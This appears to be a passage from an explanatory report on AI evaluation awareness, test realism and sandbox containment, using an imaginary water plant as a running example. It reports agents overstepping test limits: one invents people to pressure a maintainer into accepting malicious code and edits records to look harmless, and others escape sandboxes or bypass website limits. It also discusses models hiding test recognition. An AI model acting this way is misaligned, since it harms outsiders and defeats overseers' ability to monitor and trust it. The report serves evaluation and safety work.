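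For their main comparison, Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models judged each transcript by answering up to five questions, which the researchers had selected from a list of 20 to suit each model. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

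OpenAI's figures would correspond to about 0.97 on this scale. The gap may come from the material, because many of Li's real transcripts are coding sessions, which look more like coding tests than an ordinary ChatGPT conversation does. The results also depend on the wording of the question, so a percentage for "how aware" a model is means little without that wording. On transcripts from two benchmarks built around practical work, GPT-5.4 answered "test" 0 to 5 per cent of the time when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, and over 89 per cent of the time when asked about the interaction's origin.

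Li's team treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would recognise without being prompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly. A model could hide its ability by deliberately giving wrong answers, and nobody has yet tested for this.

### Recognition without comment

Counting unprompted remarks has the opposite weakness, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an example from AISI's tests of two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. The rate of unprompted remarks fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6, so someone who looked only at the remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

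One possible solution is to examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six open-weight models it examined, a simple classifier, known as a probe, could use this activity to separate tests from other prompts, while the models' outputs only partly expressed the difference. But probes may be detecting the format of the prompt. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* shows that they respond overwhelmingly to the structured layout of typical benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. A probe that recognises multiple-choice questions would score well on most benchmark data without measuring whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

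To check such tools, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create some by training an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5 per cent of answers normally and in 94 per cent when the instructions described the interaction as an evaluation.

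The team then tried to use the model's internal activity to predict the sign before it appeared. They used ten probes, 22 measures from a method that translates internal activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about such activity. None was reliable, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to check a silent model. However, the result is more about silent recognition of exam questions than of safety tests. Without a hint in its instructions, the altered model used the sign in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2 per cent of a set of alignment tests.

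### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

An AI system can recognise a test from an unrealistic environment, such as a software tool that returns obviously invented results, or from the task, such as a request that hardly anyone would make in real life. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these two cues.

Researchers wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, in which an AI auditor simulates both the users and the software tools. They had noticed that the auditor often invented suspiciously convenient tools, so they studied the messages that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and copied the agent's tools and instructions.

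To test the environment alone, they took records of real work that AISI staff had done with Claude Code, summarised each task, and had the auditor stage the same tasks in the new test environment. Models then received a real session and a staged one, and had to identify the staged one. Most did no better than guessing, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. The environment therefore contained few clues that these models could use. However, the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model had produced the staged sessions it judged, so the differences in style that Li's team later measured could have raised or lowered these figures.

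When the researchers used the same environment for the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell the scenarios from real work. In explaining how, they often cited the unusual sensitivity and high stakes of the situations. When it reasoned before answering, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of cases, compared with 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. When asked, however, the early Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the scenarios.

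The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, after people reviewed a sample of the cases an automated judge had flagged. They call this initial evidence, because a model might sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught. All four models now have successors, which may recognise more tests.

High-stakes tasks may look like tests however realistic the environment is. Souly and colleagues argue that this needn't matter, because if the same tasks occur in real use, the model will be suspicious there too, and its behaviour in the test will still be representative. In terms of the formula, t and d are both high, so their difference is small. This is right when the tasks are the same, but a deployed model may also have evidence that its work is real. A research assistant that has spent months on one company's code, and can look up its own earlier changes,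 has less reason to suspect that a sensitive request is a test than a model that receives it ten minutes into a staged conversation.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two ways to make Petri's scenarios more realistic. The first, critique refinement, takes more computing time over each of the auditor's moves:

1. The auditor writes four versions of its next message or tool result.
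2. A copy of the model under test criticises each version and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the version, and the copy picks the more realistic of the old and new texts. This happens twice for each of the four.
4. The four survivors compete in pairs, and the auditor uses the winner.

The second, called DISH, runs the model inside the software people actually use it with, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages going in and out. The instructions and tool descriptions are real, so the auditor invents only the rest.

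To measure realism, the researchers showed the model under test pairs of transcripts, one staged and one real, and counted how often it judged the staged one more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the staged one 50 per cent of the time.

| Model under test | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
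| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

On a separate set of coding scenarios, DISH raised the figure from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. It also raised the figure for the other three models, but by amounts too small to rule out chance. Combining the two methods worked best on every model in these scenarios, but even then GPT-5.5 preferred the staged transcript only 9 per cent of the time.

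These gains are real but leave a large gap, part of which is unrelated to the environment. The real transcripts in the table's comparison were ordinary chats from WildChat, so a dramatic scenario could lose because of its subject. The gains may also look larger than they are, since copies of the same model gave the feedback, chose the winning texts and judged the final result. But unprompted remarks about testing also became less frequent under critique refinement, which suggests that the improvement is more than an artefact of the judging. DISH alone left their frequency roughly unchanged.

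Realism has other drawbacks. The auditor strayed from its assigned scenario, especially with GPT-5.5, where a score for keeping to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Using input from the model under test could also allow it to steer the test, although Ahlqvist's team saw no sign of this. When the team spent similar computing time on longer audits with several alternative conversations, they found more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic scenarios. Testers who mainly want to find failures may therefore prefer the longer audits, while critique refinement is better for those who suspect that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

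### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test doesn't distort the result if the model still behaves as usual, but the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. This correlation doesn't show that awareness caused the refusals, because an alarming request could cause both the remark and the refusal. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a direct intervention that pushes a model's internal activity towards or away from test awareness. Donnelly and colleagues report that this changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models.

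By contrast, Donnelly's team cite an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how often a model goes along with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only five had a gap above 1 per cent.

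Both sets of results can be right. Deleting a sentence about testing from a model's reasoning may not remove its recognition of the test, so a small effect doesn't prove that recognition has little influence on behavior. Changing internal activity may alter more than recognition, which could also explain a large effect. The safest reading is that some models behave differently in some situations when they recognize a test, and that testers have to check the model they intend to use.

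The error can go in either direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks they will have no real consequences. In the earlier example, suppose the model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 1 per cent when it doesn't. It will then misbehave in 9.1 per cent of tests but only about 1.5 per cent of real conversations, so the tests will overstate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of about six.

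*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some models misbehave in tests to please researchers, who seem to be hoping for a striking result. The team told models that the conversation was taking place in deployment, then asked whether it was an evaluation. The models still answered "evaluation" 15 to 55 per cent of the time, and more often when the prompt was written in the style of an AI researcher. The paper argues that a model that suspects a test and misbehaves anyway can't be hiding bad intentions from its testers. The team also found that training models to be more sycophantic, meaning more eager to please, made them more sensitive to clues about testing.

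The argument is a useful warning against reading a hidden plan into every bad answer. But the suspicious models really were in an experiment, so their answers don't show that models would be as suspicious in real use. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument assumes a scheming model always acts on its suspicion. Such a model might misbehave despite the clues if it thought them unreliable.

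Tests of Google's Gemini agents offer more direct evidence that a test can produce the misbehaviour it measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar looked for sabotage using a Petri-style tool called Gram, and found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced the measured sabotage to near zero. This suggests that much of the original sabotage was a response to artificial scenarios and heavy nudging. However, removing nudges can also remove the circumstances in which an agent would really misbehave, because a real attacker or an impatient manager may supply plenty of them.

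Ahlqvist's results show that a more realistic test can change which failures appear and make a model look better or worse. Under ordinary Petri, GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted largely of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps in crude set-ups where it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had nobody else to contact. The realistic scenarios never created that situation, and its score for worrying behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it went along with harmful requests placed inside routine work, although it had refused the same kinds of request when the auditor stated them openly.

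### The detector and the assistant at the water plant

The attack detector in the imaginary water plant is unlikely to have this kind of problem. Its training rewarded only accurate predictions, not different behavior during tests, and its inputs contain no information about what the readings are for. Its test results may still not carry over to deployment because the equipment differs, but engineers can measure and reduce those differences.

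The exception is a detector that somebody has designed to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its software to recognise emissions tests from just a few measurements. A dishonest vendor could likewise program a detector to recognise the public SWaT recordings and raise an alarm at the times listed in the attack log. The owner can guard against this by staging a few attacks that the vendor hasn't seen.

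The operators' assistant is different because its language model can pick up clues from everything it reads. In a test copy of the plant, it might notice that the historian contains no readings after a certain date, or that the maintenance log has 30 entries where a real one would have thousands. It might then check its sources with unusual care and warn the operator about a planted instruction that it would have followed in real operation. It could also mistake a real emergency for an exercise if the readings are strange enough, and suggest a step it would otherwise consider too risky.

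To look for such differences with AISI's method, the owner can have the assistant answer a few hundred real operator questions again in the test copy. If the model can't tell the new transcripts from the originals, the environment is probably not giving the test away. Rewriting the log entries won't disguise a suspicious task, but the owner can have the testers repeat the red team's harmless "heron" check many times in both the live system and the copy, then compare the results. If the assistant obeyed the planted entry 30 times out of 100 at the plant and five times out of 100 in the copy, the difference would be far too large to blame on chance, and the red team's success rates from the copy would probably be too low.

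## The conflict between realistic tests and contained ones

A test becomes more like deployment when testers connect the AI system to the live internet, give it working accounts or link it to real equipment. The same connections let its actions affect people outside the test. Suppose the owner of the imaginary water plant wants to know whether a planted log entry could make an assistant email the plant's network plans to a stranger. Testing with a real email account would give a definite answer, but if the attack worked, the stranger would receive the plans.

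The usual precaution is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that models become harder to evaluate safely as they become more capable. A connection outside the sandbox that was a reasonable risk with one model may therefore be too dangerous with its successor, even if the test is the same.

### An evaluation with internet access

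In July 2026, AISI was comparing two of its cyber ranges, using 122 runs across seven models. The agents couldn't reach AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access, partly to download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report*, released that August, describes 10 runs in which agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Unlike operators in a red-team exercise, who have usually agreed to take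 part, the maintainer did not know that a test was going on.

AISI doesn't consider this an escape, because it had allowed the internet access. Other features of the test contributed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. Agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

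Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions, 21 and 3 per cent, shouldn't be treated as failure rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. Because testers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a closed range, the open connection made the test less reliable as well as more dangerous.

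AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes. It tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify in cyber tests instead of granting it by default. It added monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. It also reconsidered the design of the tests, with extra checks that an agent can solve each task in the intended way. These checks don't make the tests less realistic, because the errors they catch, such as typos in AISI's instructions, would not appear in a real attacker's instructions.

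### Whether the agents knew that the people were real

AISI could not determine when the agents understood that their actions had real effects, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, they might behave better when they knew real people were involved.

Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a transcript from one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This counts against the reassuring explanation, although it is only one transcript and the model was working on a cyberattack exercise. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The method is useful beyond this case because testers can vary what a model believes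 about its surroundings without connecting it to real systems.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models have behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. Tighter containment may make this dispute harder to settle, because a model that can reach only a few approved sites has another clue that it is in a test. Its good behaviour there is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do with open access.

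### Closed tests that leaked

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. That is very few, but testing on this scale requires an extremely reliable sandbox, since one that held in 99.99 per cent of runs would have leaked about 14 times.

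In August, Anthropic responded with an automatic monitor, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the monitor detects that a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A further review of recent internal evaluations found that models had used faulty sandbox settings, but found no resulting break-ins elsewhere.

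Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported more cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a site had restricted or charged for, and run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

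*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects website owners from the tests, but it doesn't cover staff using Claude for their own work, which is when some of the behaviour occurred. The evaluations can also no longer show how Claude treats a real website, so Anthropic will have to learn that from imitation websites or by monitoring actual use.

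### The link between a plant and its digital twin

In industry, the same conflict arises over the data link between a plant and its digital twin. Singh and colleagues point out that the link gives attackers more targets, including the data pipeline, the twin's model and the plant itself. The path from the twin back to the plant is the more obvious danger, because an intruder in the twin, or an AI agent under test there, could use it to move real valves.

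An attacker can also use the link in the other direction, to spoil the test. Suppose a tank at the water plant is 4 metres deep and holds 3 metres of water, but an intruder feeds the twin a false reading of 1.5 metres. The assistant has advised leaving the inlet pump on for half an hour, and the owner tests this in the twin. The level rises by 1 millimetre a second, so the twin's tank ends at 3.3 metres and the advice looks safe, but the real tank would overflow in less than 17 minutes. The test gives the wrong result because the twin started from a false water level, even though its equations are correct and the testers followed their procedure.

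Singh and colleagues treat this as a separate category of threat, in which the attacker targets the test apparatus or its evidence instead of the AI system. An intruder might also make a good detector raise false alarms during a trial, so that the owner doesn't buy it. An accurate twin is also worth stealing, because an intruder could rehearse on it, much as Parada's automated attackers practised on virtual networks, and a more realistic twin would make the rehearsal more useful.

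The system under test can tamper with the evidence too. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's incident, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the incidents it examined, but testers can't rely on that. They should send their logs to a computer that neither the agent nor the twin can write to.

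A one-way gateway from the control network to the twin prevents an intruder in the twin from using that connection to reach the plant, but false readings can still pass through it to the twin. To catch them, the owner needs a second source that the intruder can't alter, such as an operator who reads a gauge on the tank before an important test.

The gateway prevents the twin from requesting a lost reading again or sending a command to test whether the real valve responds. This matters little if the owner wants to check the assistant's advice, but a great deal if the owner wants to test automatic control.

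A read-only copy, such as last night's records from the historian, removes the live connection. Testers can check the copy once for signs of tampering and return to it after every run. But the copy shows the plant as it was last night, so if staff replaced a pump this morning, the test will use data from the old one.

### The US guidance

In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence issued joint guidance on test environments for AI agents. It is voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the subject. Its main recommendations are:

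- Build technical controls into every layer of the test environment, from the software around the model to the wider network.
- Use outside monitoring tools to check that a model doesn't gain access or privileges it shouldn't have.
- Search the environment for anything that would let agents persist between tests or communicate in secret.
- Attack the controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems, but use AI only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.
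- Decide in advance when to shut down a test or a model, and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart.
- Let independent auditors assess the controls.

The third recommendation would have addressed the leftover accounts in AISI's tests. The fourth matters most at the water plant, where the owner could let an AI agent attack a spare gateway on a workbench but not the one that protects the live controllers.

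The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. That advice will be hard to follow. Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress that companies depend almost entirely on AI monitors because there is so much data to review. A person spending ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would need about 23,500 hours, or more than a dozen working years. People can read a sample and the cases that a monitor flags. For the rest, the safest controls are those that work even if nobody notices a problem, such as a network with no route to the outside.

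*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, advises testers to give agents short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI could usefully have told its agents not to contact outsiders, but an instruction is a poor substitute for a barrier when the test is meant to discover what the agents will do.

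### What the precautions cost

Cutting off the internet makes some models look less capable than they are, because an agent that can't download a tool may fail at a task it would complete in real use. Testers can supply a local library of software, which would have met AISI's need for downloads without letting agents post anything. But the library will lack anything the testers didn't think to include, as well as details of flaws published after they built it. A success in an offline test still shows what the model can do, but a failure is weak evidence that an attacker with internet access would fail too.

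Automatic monitoring can distort results in a less obvious way. Suppose a monitor ends the task whenever it suspects an escape, and it wrongly suspects one harmless action in 1,000. The chance that it cuts short a harmless run of n actions is:

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 5 per cent for a run of 50 actions and about 39 per cent for a run of 500. Difficult tasks usually take more actions, so if testers count interrupted runs as failures, the model will look worse at difficult tasks than it is. Leaving those runs out doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining runs will be mostly short. It would be better to pause the run, have a person look at the action, and continue if it was harmless.

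Even when testers are right to stop an agent, they lose information. For example, they learn that it tried to send a message to an outsider, but not whether the outsider would have believed the message.

### Three compromises

Testers who want some realism without full exposure have three main options. The table applies them to the water plant.

| | Simulated services | Read-only access | Supervised field trial |
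|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An imitation email system with invented recipients | The assistant searches real records but can't change them | The assistant advises one shift, and a second person approves each change |
| What is real | The AI system and its software | The data as well | The data, equipment and people |
| What it can't show | How real people and services would respond | What happens after the system acts | How the system handles emergencies too dangerous to stage |
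| Main remaining risk | A fault in the isolation | Confidential data leaking out | Harm before anyone intervenes |

Simulated services are best for measuring a danger that testers already know about. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute published a simulated test of unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers, the kind of behaviour it had seen outside simulations in July. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Using simulations let the institute compare the models without involving another unsuspecting software maintainer.

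The best argument for live tests is that a simulation's designers have to decide what to include. AISI says that it didn't anticipate the extent or severity of what its agents did in July, so it had no reason to build imitation maintainers. That doesn't justify unrestricted access, because closer monitoring could have revealed the same intentions at the first attempt. Having a language model improvise the simulation's responses, as Williams and colleagues did for coding agents, also helps with unforeseen actions, but the responses may be wrong.

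Read-only access makes tests less realistic for some systems than for others. The plant's assistant can't operate equipment, so a read-only test closely matches its real job. For an AI controller, the same restriction prevents testing how it operates equipment, which is what most needs testing. Read-only access is also less safe on the internet than inside the plant, because even a request to read a web page sends some information to whoever runs the site.

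A supervised field trial is the most realistic of the three, but it depends on a stop control that works in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

Suppose the water in a tank is 300 millimetres below the rim and rising by 1 millimetre a second. The staff have five minutes before it overflows. If they take two minutes to notice, one to decide and ten seconds to stop the pump, the water stops 110 millimetres below the rim.

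AISI's incident shows that the time taken to detect a problem is more worrying than the time taken to stop it. The activity began on 25 July, but the alert didn't come until 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation.

Some actions can't be corrected in time. Nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it, or chlorine once it has reached a kitchen tap. In a field trial at the plant, the owner should therefore fit the dosing pump with a mechanical limit that the assistant, the operators and the supervisory software can't change. With that limit, the trial can't show whether the assistant would have got a dangerous dose into the water by persuading an operator, but it can still show whether the operator tried to give one.
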